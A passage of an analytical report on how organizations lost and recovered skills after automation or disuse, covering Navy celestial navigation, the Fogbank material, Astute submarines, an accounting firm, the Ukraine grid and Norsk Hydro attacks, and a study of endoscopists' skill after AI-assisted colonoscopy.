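Reports differ on whether the Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in 1998 or 2006 because the academy did it in stages. According to the Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the academy cut the required second-year course in 1998, after a review that began in 1996 judged it outdated, but kept some lessons. The Navigator's Newsletter, a publication for enthusiasts, reported a plan to spend less time on hand calculation and to introduce students to the software that ships used. Arneson (2015), in *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's announcement of the subject's return, dates its removal from the academy to 2006.

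| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy cuts its full course but keeps some lessons |
| 2000 | The Navy's officer training programme at civilian universities stops teaching the subject |
| 2006 | The academy drops what remained, and the Navy ends training in the fleet |
| 2011 | Training returns for ships' navigators and assistant navigators |
| 2015 | The academy introduces three hours of lessons |
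| 2015 to 2017 | Training returns for enlisted sailors; accounts differ on the year |

Lowe says celestial navigation training for enlisted sailors returned in 2015. A Navy spokeswoman told *Ocean Navigator* magazine that their curriculum would be ready in 2016. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*, say basic lessons returned in 2017 for both junior officers and quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate. A decision in 2015 followed by classes a year or two later would fit all three accounts.

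Ships' navigators therefore went about five years without formal training, and the academy's students about nine. Many people in the Navy could still do the work. The senior quartermaster on the Eisenhower, who had started practising in 1999, was teaching junior sailors in 2020. The Navy restarted formal training while some of the earlier graduates were still serving.

In NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training, said the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation because young officers had limited training time and needed to learn a complicated electronic chart system. The electronic systems later became easier to use, which freed some of that time. White also wanted officers to understand the basics, and the armed forces were increasingly worried that an enemy could jam GPS or shoot down its satellites.

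### Three hours of lessons

The academy restored very little at first. Third-year students had three hours on the subject within a broader navigation course, which Arneson describes as slide presentations with homework and tests. An academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. In the 1990s, the academy had tested students on the sextant, sometimes requiring them to enter 20 figures for a single star.

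Nearly 600 students also gained some experience at sea on summer cruises aboard the academy's patrol craft and sailing boats. Arneson reports that they gained a practical understanding of the benefits of celestial navigation and of a navigator's daily work, but this is much less than the ability to find a ship's position alone.

Ocean Navigator reported that officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, received 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, including the full calculation, compared with three hours at the academy. Because these officers were the ones who would navigate ships, the academy's figure alone understates the revival.

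Captain Timothy Tisch, an instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy in Kings Point, New York, shared teaching materials with the Naval Academy. A Merchant Marine Academy spokesman told the Associated Press that the school had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants, although museums and yacht owners had asked for them in 1998.

Few professional skills would be easier to revive than celestial navigation. Textbooks explain the method, the sextant is simple, and learners can check every answer against GPS. Other schools still taught it, and the Navy still employed people who had learned it before the courses closed.

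### From the classroom to the open ocean

Sailors who have taken a course in celestial navigation may still not practise it. Since 2015, Navy rules have required ships to complete a set of celestial navigation tasks every day. O'Donnell, who runs the Navy's course for ship navigators in Newport, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one. Fewer than half said yes, and most admitted that celestial navigation was the first duty they dropped when administrative work piled up. The students were training to be navigators and assistant navigators, so other officers had probably practised even less.

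The Coast Guard Academy dropped celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008 and later restored it. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, most of the Coast Guard's sextants still got more attention from people taking inventory than from officers on watch.

The best evidence that a Navy crew can do the work comes from the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship. In February 2022 it sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California while its navigators worked without GPS, electronic charts or the Navy's star-sight software. O'Donnell was on board, and Chlaupek, then named Stanton, was the ship's navigator. The ship strayed five nautical miles from its planned track on the first day but stayed within two for the rest of the voyage. By the end, the navigators' positions were consistently within one nautical mile of the track.

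The crew had prepared for months. According to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*, Chlaupek had been teaching them since joining the ship in April 2021. They had also plotted courses by the stars on two earlier ocean crossings, when they could check their work against GPS. During the voyage, another team below the bridge tracked the ship on GPS, with orders to intervene if it strayed ten nautical miles.

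The work also took far more labour than reading a screen. Chlaupek and O'Donnell were on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the calculations alone took three to four hours. They routinely went 12 hours at night without a new position, and cloud twice extended the gap to more than 15 hours. At 16 knots, a ship steering one degree off course for 12 hours ends up more than three nautical miles from its track, so each decision had to be right for a long time.

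The voyage shows that a well-prepared Navy crew can cross part of an ocean by the stars. But this crew had an unusually committed navigator and a visiting expert, so its success doesn't establish what an average crew would do if GPS failed without warning. O'Donnell and Chlaupek believe that most navigators have the training to make a similar voyage if they use the software for the calculations. The destroyer USS Porter completed a similar crossing of the Atlantic in June 2023, which makes the Essex's voyage seem less exceptional.

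The Navy has since increased training. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026), the Newport course grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and ships now have orders to practise celestial navigation whenever they cross open ocean. The department notes that ships routinely deploy to areas where an enemy could block GPS or feed it false positions. It credits the longer course with raising enlisted sailors' pass rates by 17%, and O'Donnell says graduates boast of sailing 3,000 miles without GPS.

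Passing a course doesn't guarantee competence two years later, as the medical students in Tatel's example found with first aid. The Navy could measure competence directly by having ordinary crews fix their position by the stars at short notice, then comparing the result with GPS.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead that submarines carry. Its composition is classified, and its makers had no civilian colleagues to ask for help. The United States made it in the 1980s at a plant that closed in the 1990s. Workers later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant for test quantities.

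The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, needed the material Fogbank again when it began refurbishing the W76 warhead in 2000. By then it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

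NNSA saw the danger in time and made a reasonable plan to open a new plant two years before the first refurbished warhead was due, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and look into a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and the agency moved money away from the pilot plant for a time. It dropped the substitute early, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet in its own review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

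In March 2007, six months before the first warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was completed in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready. The $92 million figure sometimes cited includes the substitute's cost twice.

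The date of the first refurbished warhead is uncertain. Physics Today's *Refurbishing US nuclear warheads is now behind schedule* (2009) relayed a newspaper report from that June that the Navy had received no warheads and that the first one was still in pieces. NNSA said two months later that Fogbank was not delaying delivery.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's Nuclear Weapons Journal, explains what had gone wrong. The original material had depended on an impurity that the modern process removed, and nobody had recorded the impurity's importance. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also treats the impurity as central. The group, which favours disarmament, argues that the recovery proved existing programmes could maintain the warheads without new designs.

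Retaining the original staff might not have prevented this problem, because they apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered. Polanyi's swimmer also succeeds without knowing why, but the same technique works in any pool. The Fogbank workers' success depended partly on what was in their ingredients, so they too could have failed if the ingredients changed. A magazine issue from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes the lab's considerable current effort to preserve and teach weapons knowledge. Records and interviews preserve only what somebody noticed, so an organization that closes a production line should probably also keep samples of the ingredients and the finished product.

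### Lost knowledge or bad management?

NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the normal difficulties of starting a new plant, which retirements had made worse. The agency may well have had the written recipe, but that wouldn't have been enough to make Fogbank if the recipe omitted a necessary condition.

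The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO had found mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. GAO did observe that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's delay. But the plan that NNSA mismanaged included time to relearn the process. The agency had estimated that perfecting it would take two years, which was about the time between the plant's opening and successful production in spring 2008. Better management could have kept the programme on time by starting the relearning earlier, but NNSA would still have had to do it.

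NNSA found a different solution for the B61 bomb. It needed a material that it no longer made, and after failing to develop a replacement, it recovered the old material from decommissioned bombs. This worked because the military had dropped a requirement that the old material couldn't meet and had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two thirds. Organizations can sometimes salvage an old product in this way, but they can't store a surgeon's or an auditor's work for later use.

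### Could the world forget how to build nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that design depends on judgment, which newcomers acquire by working with experienced designers and comparing predictions with test results. In their view, if design and testing stopped long enough for the last people with that judgment to die without successors, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons would have to invent much of the design again.

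Other countries' nuclear weapons programmes give some support to the idea that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. Several took longer than the wartime American project, even though their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Politics and money also slowed some of these programmes, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the extra time.

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. The Fogbank case is a partial test of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. It supports the claim that documents leave out important things, even when a wealthy and highly motivated organization wrote them. But scientists were able to discover the missing fact and write it down. NNSA also recovered the process within years, because it had a pilot plant and could test the product against a known standard. A country that had lost all its designers, plants and test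 data would have a much harder task. Even then, MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument implies delay and expense rather than permanent loss.

### Britain's Astute submarines

Designing a submarine depends more on the kind of judgment MacKenzie and Spinardi described. In the three decades after its first nuclear submarine, Britain built 26, all but three at the shipyard in Barrow. More than 13,000 people worked there during those years. The research organization RAND examined what happened next in a 2011 study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, part of the series *Learning from Experience*.

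The ministry signed the contract for the Astute class in March 1997. The yard was still building the last submarine of the previous Vanguard class, which it launched in 1998. It laid the first Astute's keel in January 2001, so the break in construction was fairly short, but the gap in design was almost 20 years.

By then the yard's workforce had fallen to about 3,000. Many designers and engineers had retired or changed careers, and those who remained were also working on an oil supply ship and amphibious ships. Designing these relatively simple vessels kept people employed but gave them little preparation for designing a densely packed nuclear submarine. Many suppliers had left the industry, so the ministry could no longer get equipment it had expected to reuse.

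The ministry had also lost much of its ability to judge the work. It had cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four and left most decisions to the main contractor, GEC Marconi, which had never designed a submarine. The ministry therefore had little idea how badly the project was going. In August 2002 it emerged that the programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

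In 2003 the ministry arranged help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its experienced designers and managers joined the work, roughly a dozen in Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They helped set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer ways of assembling a submarine. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director at Barrow. The yard launched HMS Astute in June 2007, and the Royal Navy commissioned it in August 2010. According to official figures from 2009 cited by RAND, the first submarine was 57 months late and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53%, over its original price.

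Lost skill caused only part of this. The ministry had expected the new design software to save labour, but the software raised costs. The yard changed owners three times in less than five years. The contract paid for installed pipes and cables before the design was complete, so workers had to rip some of them out. RAND also mentions higher inflation than the contract had assumed. The 57 months are therefore not an estimate of how long it takes to rebuild a design team.

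RAND criticized the ministry for setting the price and schedule without allowing for the gap. It didn't conclude that Britain should have kept designing submarines merely to stay in practice. U.S. Naval Institute's *How to Build a Better Submarine* (2012) draws on the same series and advises shipbuilders to document past lessons and use them, because their skills will otherwise atrophy. Documents would presumably have helped at Barrow, but the programme recovered with the help of experienced people.

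### Comparing the three revivals

| | US Navy: celestial navigation | US nuclear programme: Fogbank | Britain: Astute submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time unused | About 5 years without training for ships' navigators, 9 at the academy | Up to 10 years before work in the pilot plant, about 15 before the new plant opened | Almost 20 years between designs; a short break in construction |
| What was lost | Training and regular practice | Experienced staff, the plant and an unrecorded condition of the process | Designers, suppliers and government overseers |
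| Time to resume | About 10 months of preparation on one ship; unknown for the fleet | About 8 years from the start of refurbishment, 2 from the opening of the plant | 13 years from contract to commissioning, nearly 5 of them delay |
| Source of the skill | Veterans, textbooks and the Merchant Marine Academy | Experiments by the programme's own laboratories and plants, with help from industry | Remaining staff and about 100 people from Electric Boat |

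The times to resume aren't directly comparable, because a submarine takes many years to design and build even with no loss of skill, while a sailor can learn to take a star sight within weeks. For Astute, the delay is more informative than the total time, though the delay had several causes.

The length of the gap doesn't explain the differences very well either. At most of the forgetting rates economists have estimated from production records, almost no skill would remain after ten years, so another ten would hardly matter. The sources of knowledge still available to the organizations seem to have mattered more. The Navy had books and working practitioners, the Barrow yard could hire experts from abroad, and NNSA had to find the missing condition by experiment.

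### Depending on someone else's skill

An organization can get a lost skill from outside only if someone else has had a reason to keep practising it. Electric Boat could help Britain because American taxpayers had kept paying for submarines to be designed and built while Britain paused. The two governments also had to agree, which would have been unlikely between rivals. Secrecy ruled out this kind of help for Fogbank, at least from anyone who had made it before.

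The Navy had several outside sources of skill in celestial navigation. One was the Merchant Marine Academy. Another was Maine Maritime Academy, which, Ocean Navigator reported, still required its students to be proficient and gave them sextant practice at sea. But such sources can disappear. Retired Navy captain Terry Carraway founded the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep in touch with people who could teach the subject in an emergency. It grew to more than 500 navigators but disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway told the Associated Press, the old navigators had died. That was four years before the Navy ended its training and nine years before it wanted instructors again.

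Merchant schools and the armed forces had different needs, which may be why some kept teaching the subject while others dropped it. Competing companies tend to automate at the same time, so they are less likely to find another organization that has kept the skill. A company that relies on outside help should check regularly whether the source still does the work and how many people it could spare, since Electric Boat's 100 staff were enough for one British yard but would not have been enough for five.

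### The revivals nobody wrote about

All three organizations eventually recovered some of their ability, but these cases don't show how often revival succeeds. Fogbank is well documented because Congress asked its auditor to investigate, and Astute because it ran so far over budget. The return of the sextant made a good newspaper story. An office that found its old written procedure and went back to working by hand the same day would leave no public record, so published cases probably make revival look harder than it usually is.

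Failed attempts to revive a skill are also likely to go unrecorded when the organization finds it can manage without the skill. NNSA's failed replacement for the B61 material could easily have gone unrecorded if GAO had not been auditing the programme. Leaving out such failures makes success look more common than it is, though nobody knows which omission has the larger effect.

The three organizations also had government money and years to relearn. The Navy had the easiest conditions, because GPS kept working while its sailors practised with the sextant. An organization whose automated system has already failed has to relearn the task while people are waiting for the work.

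## Organizations that had to work without their automation

The most closely observed case of an organization taking back an automated task is the accounting firm that had lost its skill in fixed-asset accounting. Its managers chose when to replace the software, whereas cyberattacks disabled the systems of electricity companies in Ukraine and the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro without warning.

### An accounting firm without its software

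Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call the firm AccComp to protect its identity. It has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units does accounting for other companies, including energy producers with large, complicated assets. In 2008 the unit began using a program the researchers call FAMSyst. In 2015 senior managers replaced FAMSyst and the general accounting system with a single product because they wanted everyone on the same platform. The new product had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

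When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over several years, which is called depreciation. The amount in the accounts may differ from the amount in the tax return. If the company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts one year and claims €25,000 on its tax return, somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and allow for it in later years. Otherwise the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace. FAMSyst calculated both amounts, tracked the difference and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

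The researchers found the case by accident in November 2016, when they were interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling to manage fixed assets without FAMSyst. The study grew to 25 interviews with 16 people, ending in September 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the company that made FAMSyst, and one at the national association of accounting firms.

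One accountant with 15 years at the firm and extensive experience of fixed assets no longer felt sure how to do the task. More seriously, nobody recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns after the change, because FAMSyst had always done it and the accountants hadn't known it was part of the job. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier article on the same firm, reports that the missing entries eventually covered two years. AccComp had to bring in consultants from FAMSyst's maker to reconstruct them, and one accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

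Accountants who have forgotten how to do a step can look it up, but only if they know the step exists. This is a problem for Frimpong's proposal that organizations interview operators before withdrawing a system. AccComp's accountants told management what they wanted from the new product, but they couldn't ask for a function they had never noticed. One of them recalled that the people choosing the new system had left out a "luxury feature" without realizing that it was this function. The firm would probably have found the gap if it had prepared one set of accounts by hand while FAMSyst was still running and compared the results.

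The 2018 article reports that one of the accountants had never managed fixed assets by hand, because FAMSyst was already doing most of the work when she started. She needed to learn the task rather than relearn it, as her colleague did. Neither article reports how much faster the colleague recovered.

### Why nobody noticed

FAMSyst rarely made mistakes. Before 2008, the accountants regularly exchanged messages with the tax office about errors and unclear figures. These messages almost stopped once the software produced the reports, so the team looked more competent to outsiders than before.

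AccComp had taken some precautions. It appointed one accountant as FAMSyst's "key user", who attended outside courses and passed on the material to the others. But outside training was optional for everyone else, and nobody tested what the accountants knew. One of them recalled paying little attention in the internal sessions, since the software would apply any new tax rules anyway. FAMSyst could also explain its calculations at the press of a key, but the accountants seldom used the explanations.

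The head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting well and was surprised by how little the team now knew. When she asked where a number in a tax report came from, an accountant replied that it came from the FAMSyst report. She could easily have asked that question in any of the previous years. The key user, who held most of AccComp's remaining expertise and whose job depended on FAMSyst, disliked the decision to drop the system and left soon afterwards.

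### How reliance can feed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a set of feedback loops. The main one concerns the individual accountant:

1. The task is tedious and difficult, so the accountant leaves it to the software.
2. The software gets it right, and the accountant stops worrying about it.
3. The accountant then pays less attention to what the software is doing, makes less effort to keep up with the rules, and checks the reports less carefully.
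4. The accountant's skill declines, so doing the task by hand would now be harder than before.
5. This makes the software more attractive, and the accountant relies on it more.

A similar loop involves managers. Because the software saves time and the unit's results improve, they see no reason to insist on training. Accountants who don't have to maintain their skills become even less attentive, which again makes them more dependent on the software.

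By contrast, people who keep doing a difficult task carefully get better at it and find it less of a burden. But this takes months or years, while software makes the work easier from the first day, so people under pressure will tend to choose the software. In the model, explanations can help users understand the task, but they can also reassure users that an explanation will be there if they ever need one, which seems to have been their main effect at AccComp.

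The interviews contain an example of each step, but they can't establish that the loop caused the loss. FAMSyst did most of the task from the beginning, so the accountants largely stopped practising in 2008. Their skill could have decayed through disuse even if they never became more complacent. Evidence for the loop would have to show that reliance increased over time, for example that the accountants checked most reports in 2009 and hardly any in 2014. They remembered becoming less careful, but they were looking back over many years and already knew the outcome.

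If disuse alone causes the loss of skill, only regular work by hand will prevent it. If complacency contributes, an employer can also slow the loss by requiring staff to check the software's output and attend courses while the software does the work.

The researchers did not test anyone's skill before, during or after the years with FAMSyst, and they acknowledge that they can't say when the skill disappeared. Only four of the people they interviewed had lost skill themselves. Practising accountants who looked at the model found it relevant to their own work, which is a reason to take it seriously but doesn't test whether it is true. The 2018 and 2023 articles describe the same firm, so they count as one case. The firm used FAMSyst for more than a decade according to the 2018 article, but for seven years according to the 2023 article. The later figure is probably better because it is based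 on more interviews.

### Two years of relearning

Managers wanted the accountants, rather than a computer system, to have the knowledge. The accountants, like the people in Park and colleagues' model, wanted to go back to the automation. When they asked for the automatic functions back, management refused and, for a time, enforced the ban.

The accountants learned partly from the old software, FAMSyst, which they could still open offline to look at the records of long-standing clients. They copied its tax form into a spreadsheet, tried to work out how it had calculated each figure, and compared their own calculations with its earlier results. This settled some of the simpler cases. For the rest, they read the manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and paid FAMSyst's maker for help with the hardest problems. AccComp held workshops, sent the accountants on courses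 run by the chamber of commerce, and this time made attendance compulsory. It also had them write manuals as they learned.

By mid-2017, roughly two years after the firm replaced FAMSyst, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Those two years include the months before anyone realized that something was wrong, so the relearning itself was shorter. The accountants may not have fully recovered their skills, and the evidence that they improved is what they and their managers told the researchers.

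Lost skill explains only part of their difficulty. Managing fixed assets by hand was slow and unpleasant even before 2008, when the accountants still knew how to do it. One accountant who used to do some fixed-asset work alongside her other duties spent most of her time on it after the change. Even a team that had kept all its skills would have needed more hours. AccComp later tried to automate the repetitive parts in its new system while keeping the accountants responsible for understanding the work.

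### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers switched off more than 50 electrical substations belonging to three regional companies in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attack also left the companies unable to switch the substations back on remotely, so crews drove out and did it by hand.

SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by a cybersecurity training organization, reports that all services were back within three to six hours. One company lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers and restored everyone's power in about three and a half hours. The remote controls took far longer to repair. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the companies were still operating the substations by hand more than two months later.

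The Ukrainian crews could work manually because they had never really stopped doing so. E&E News attributes the quick recovery to manual controls left from the Soviet period and to crews who knew where to go. Ordinary equipment failures had also given those crews plenty of practice, and the companies kept trucks ready for the purpose. Because the skill survived alongside automation in Ukraine, the case offers little evidence about what happens when people haven't done a job for seven years.

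The job was also well suited to manual work. According to SANS, a local grid whose control system fails continues to supply power until something changes, such as a switch opening. Once the crews had closed the switches, they had to watch the equipment and respond to problems, but they didn't have to make a new decision every minute, as people running air traffic control by hand for two months would.

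Even so, keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes more than four employees on 40-hour weeks, because a week has 168 hours. For 50 substations, that is about 210 people. A company that has cut its field crews might therefore be able to restore power once but not keep its substations staffed afterward. The published accounts don't give the number of substations the companies staffed, or for how long.

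SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage lasted only hours and affected few of the country's customers. The same crews might not have coped with an outage ten times as large.

### Norsk Hydro on paper

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had 35,000 employees in 40 countries when ransomware locked its data on 19 March 2019. The company refused to pay and disconnected its computers. Staff took reference manuals out of filing cabinets, called in retired colleagues and did whatever work they could by hand.

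How well manual workarounds performed depended on what a plant made. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*, issued eight days after the attack, reports that four of the company's five business areas were running at normal capacity with manual workarounds. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, presses heated aluminium through shaped openings to make parts for carmakers, builders and others. It lost about half its output at first, according to Claims Journal (2019), and its Building Systems unit had only just restarted when the update was issued.

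The figures on the recovery come from trade press reports, Harbor Aluminum's *Extrusion production still down 50% at Hydro’s Building Systems unit* (2019) for late March and Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* for early April.

| Date in 2019 | Building Systems, share of normal output | Other extrusion units, share of normal output |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 20% | 70 to 80% |
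| 28 March | 40 to 50% | 80 to 85% |
| Early April | About 60% | About 85% |

Progress then slowed. Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) reported that five weeks after the attack, the extrusion business as a whole was still producing around 85% of its normal output and still relying on workarounds. That may be about as much as manual work could produce, and the last 15% may have required the computers. However, all these figures come from the company, and a business with dozens of plants can calculate "normal" output in more than one way.

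The smelters kept production normal for weeks, but doing so took extra labour that output figures alone would not show. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* lists smelting and rolling as "running as normal, with higher degree of manual operation".

### Lost orders rather than lost skill

Most of the trouble at Hydro's extrusion plants seems to have come from missing information. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but staff at an extrusion plant have to know which shape each customer ordered, how much, and where to send it. A competitor told Argus Media that Hydro could make metal but not deliver it, because it no longer had its customers' order numbers and shipping addresses.

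BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how employees at one plant telephoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text message or to personal email accounts. The employees bought nearly all the printers and paper at a local shop and printed each order using old computers the plant had in storage. Salespeople, who couldn't do their usual work, put on safety gear and carried the orders to the machines.

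A plant in Belgium was luckier. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack* reports that a long-serving sales manager had printed the entire order book hours before anyone discovered the attack, and the printout became the basis of a complete manual system. Workers at the other plants presumably knew their trade just as well but had no such printout.

Hydro also seems to have had trouble delivering what it made. Its extrusion business sold 8% less metal in the first quarter of 2019 than a year earlier, according to Argus Media's *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge*. The attack affected only the last 13 of the quarter's 90 days. Losing half of sales on each of those days would reduce the quarter's total by about 7%, but by the end of March most of the plants were making well over half their normal output, so lost production probably doesn't explain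 the whole drop. Finished metal that lacked a delivery address could account for some of the rest, although demand may also have been weaker than the year before.

Hydro's call to retired employees is the best sign that it had lost some skill as well. If the current staff had known how to do everything without computers, the company would have had less reason to call them. But none of the accounts record how many retirees came, what they did, or whether the plants could have managed without them. They may have supplied forgotten methods, or just extra experienced help in a very busy month.

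Hospitals depend even more heavily on their records. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems across the country, and hospital staff went back to paper. Restoring nearly all the systems took about four months. Doctors could still examine patients but couldn't call up earlier scans for comparison, and laboratories could analyse blood samples but had no quick way to send the results to the wards. Practice at treating patients without computers might have made the paper system faster, particularly for younger staff who had only ever ordered tests on a screen, but it wouldn't have restored access to the old scans.

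### A planned withdrawal can go worse than a sudden failure

AccComp took about two years to show clear improvement despite having time to prepare, while the Ukrainian companies, which had no warning, restored power the same evening. This was mainly because the Ukrainian crews were in practice, unlike AccComp's accountants, but how each organization lost its system also mattered.

| | AccComp | Ukrainian electricity companies | Norsk Hydro's extrusion business |
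|---|---|---|---|
| Time unused | 7 years | Little or none | Unknown |
| What was lost | Practice, knowledge of a necessary step, and the one remaining specialist | Remote control of substations | Orders, addresses and computer systems; perhaps some older methods |
| Time to resume | About 2 years to clear improvement | 3 to 6 hours to restore power | About 5 weeks to reach roughly 85% of normal output, with workarounds |
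| Source of the skill | The old software, its maker's consultants, courses and colleagues | The companies' own crews | Current staff and retired employees; customers resupplied the orders |

Everyone at the Ukrainian companies knew the power was out and could tell when they had restored it. But AccComp's new system appeared to be working while the accountants continued to produce incorrect balance sheets. An organization that resumes a task by hand may therefore need an independent check on the results more urgently than it needs speed.

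People will also put up with more in an emergency. Hydro's sales staff were willing to carry paper around a factory, and its customers to send their orders twice, because both expected the computers to return. AccComp's accountants, with no such prospect, had to do the work to the full legal standard, on top of their other duties, for as long as the firm kept its clients. Hydro could also move people whose normal work had stopped, whereas in a planned withdrawal everyone else still has their normal work to do.

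On the other hand, AccComp kept its data. Its accountants could study seven years of FAMSyst's results, which a ransomware attack might have made inaccessible. A planned withdrawal should be much easier to manage than an attack if the organization uses its advantages. It can keep the old system available for reference, run both methods side by side for a while, and hand over a few clients at a time. AccComp only kept the old system available, and only for some clients. Relying on old results is less useful if the organization is withdrawing the system because it gives wrong answers, since staff would learn the same mistakes.

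We can't reliably compare planned and sudden losses in general from these cases. AccComp became known because researchers happened to be in the building, while Hydro and the Ukrainian companies became known partly because they coped so well.

### Manual controls and drills

The evidence for keeping manual equipment is fairly strong because the mechanism is simple. If the Ukrainian substations had not had manual switches, the crews' knowledge would have been useless. The Christian Science Monitor's *What companies and the government can learn from the Ukraine grid cyberattack* quotes a security chief at the American power company Exelon, who credited the manual resetting with limiting the damage. But all three companies had both the controls and the crews, so nobody can tell from this attack how much each contributed.

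E&E News describes a proposal by three grid security specialists to put people and non-programmable controls back into the most important parts of the American grid. One of them remembered an employee called Fred, who slept at a substation with his dog and changed settings when asked. A bill in Congress included $11.5 million to test whether older kinds of control could withstand a remote attack.

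There are good objections to bringing Fred back everywhere. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread over several states. If a company has 300 substations and 20 crews, each crew has to visit 15 substations, and if each visit takes an hour including the drive, the last customers wait 15 hours. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, called pursuing manual control at the expense of better digital defences "a step backward". Both objections are partly about cost. A company could, for example, keep manual controls and crews for hospitals and water pumps and rely on better security for the rest.

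There is much less evidence for drills. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to rehearse their response to an attack, vary the scenarios, and involve the people who operate the grid in planning how to restore it. They also recommend being able to run parts of the network as separate islands if some equipment can't be repaired quickly. This is sensible advice from people who know the field, but SANS and E-ISAC don't compare companies that drill with companies that don't.

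An organization can have a written recovery plan and still not know whether it would work. US regulators reviewed nine utilities and found that all had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. E&E News reports that the review still listed 102 pages of improvements, including ways to find out whether the plans would work in practice and whether spare equipment would be available.

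AccComp is an example of a firm with a weak fallback, since none of its precautions required its accountants to prepare a set of accounts without FAMSyst. Such an exercise would have taken a few days a year. It would have had to include the unusual assets, because the accountants had kept some grasp of the ordinary ones.

A good drill would also remove access to computerized data. During the attack, Hydro's plants discovered that they needed order numbers and addresses on paper, which the Belgian plant had only by chance. A factory could check for this problem on a quiet afternoon by running one production line for four hours without its computers and recording how much it made, how much of that it could ship, and how many extra people it needed. If output fell to 60% of normal, the manager could see whether the cause was slow work, missing orders or too few workers, each of which has a different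 remedy.

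## Tests of professionals after they have worked with AI

AccComp never tested its accountants before it automated their work, so nobody could say how much skill they had lost. Better records exist for colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics track each doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, and clinics that use them can compare doctors' unaided detection rates from before and after they introduced the AI.

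### Four Polish clinics

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were part of a trial that randomly switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

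The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). They found advanced adenomas about as often as before, so any extra misses were probably mostly smaller growths.

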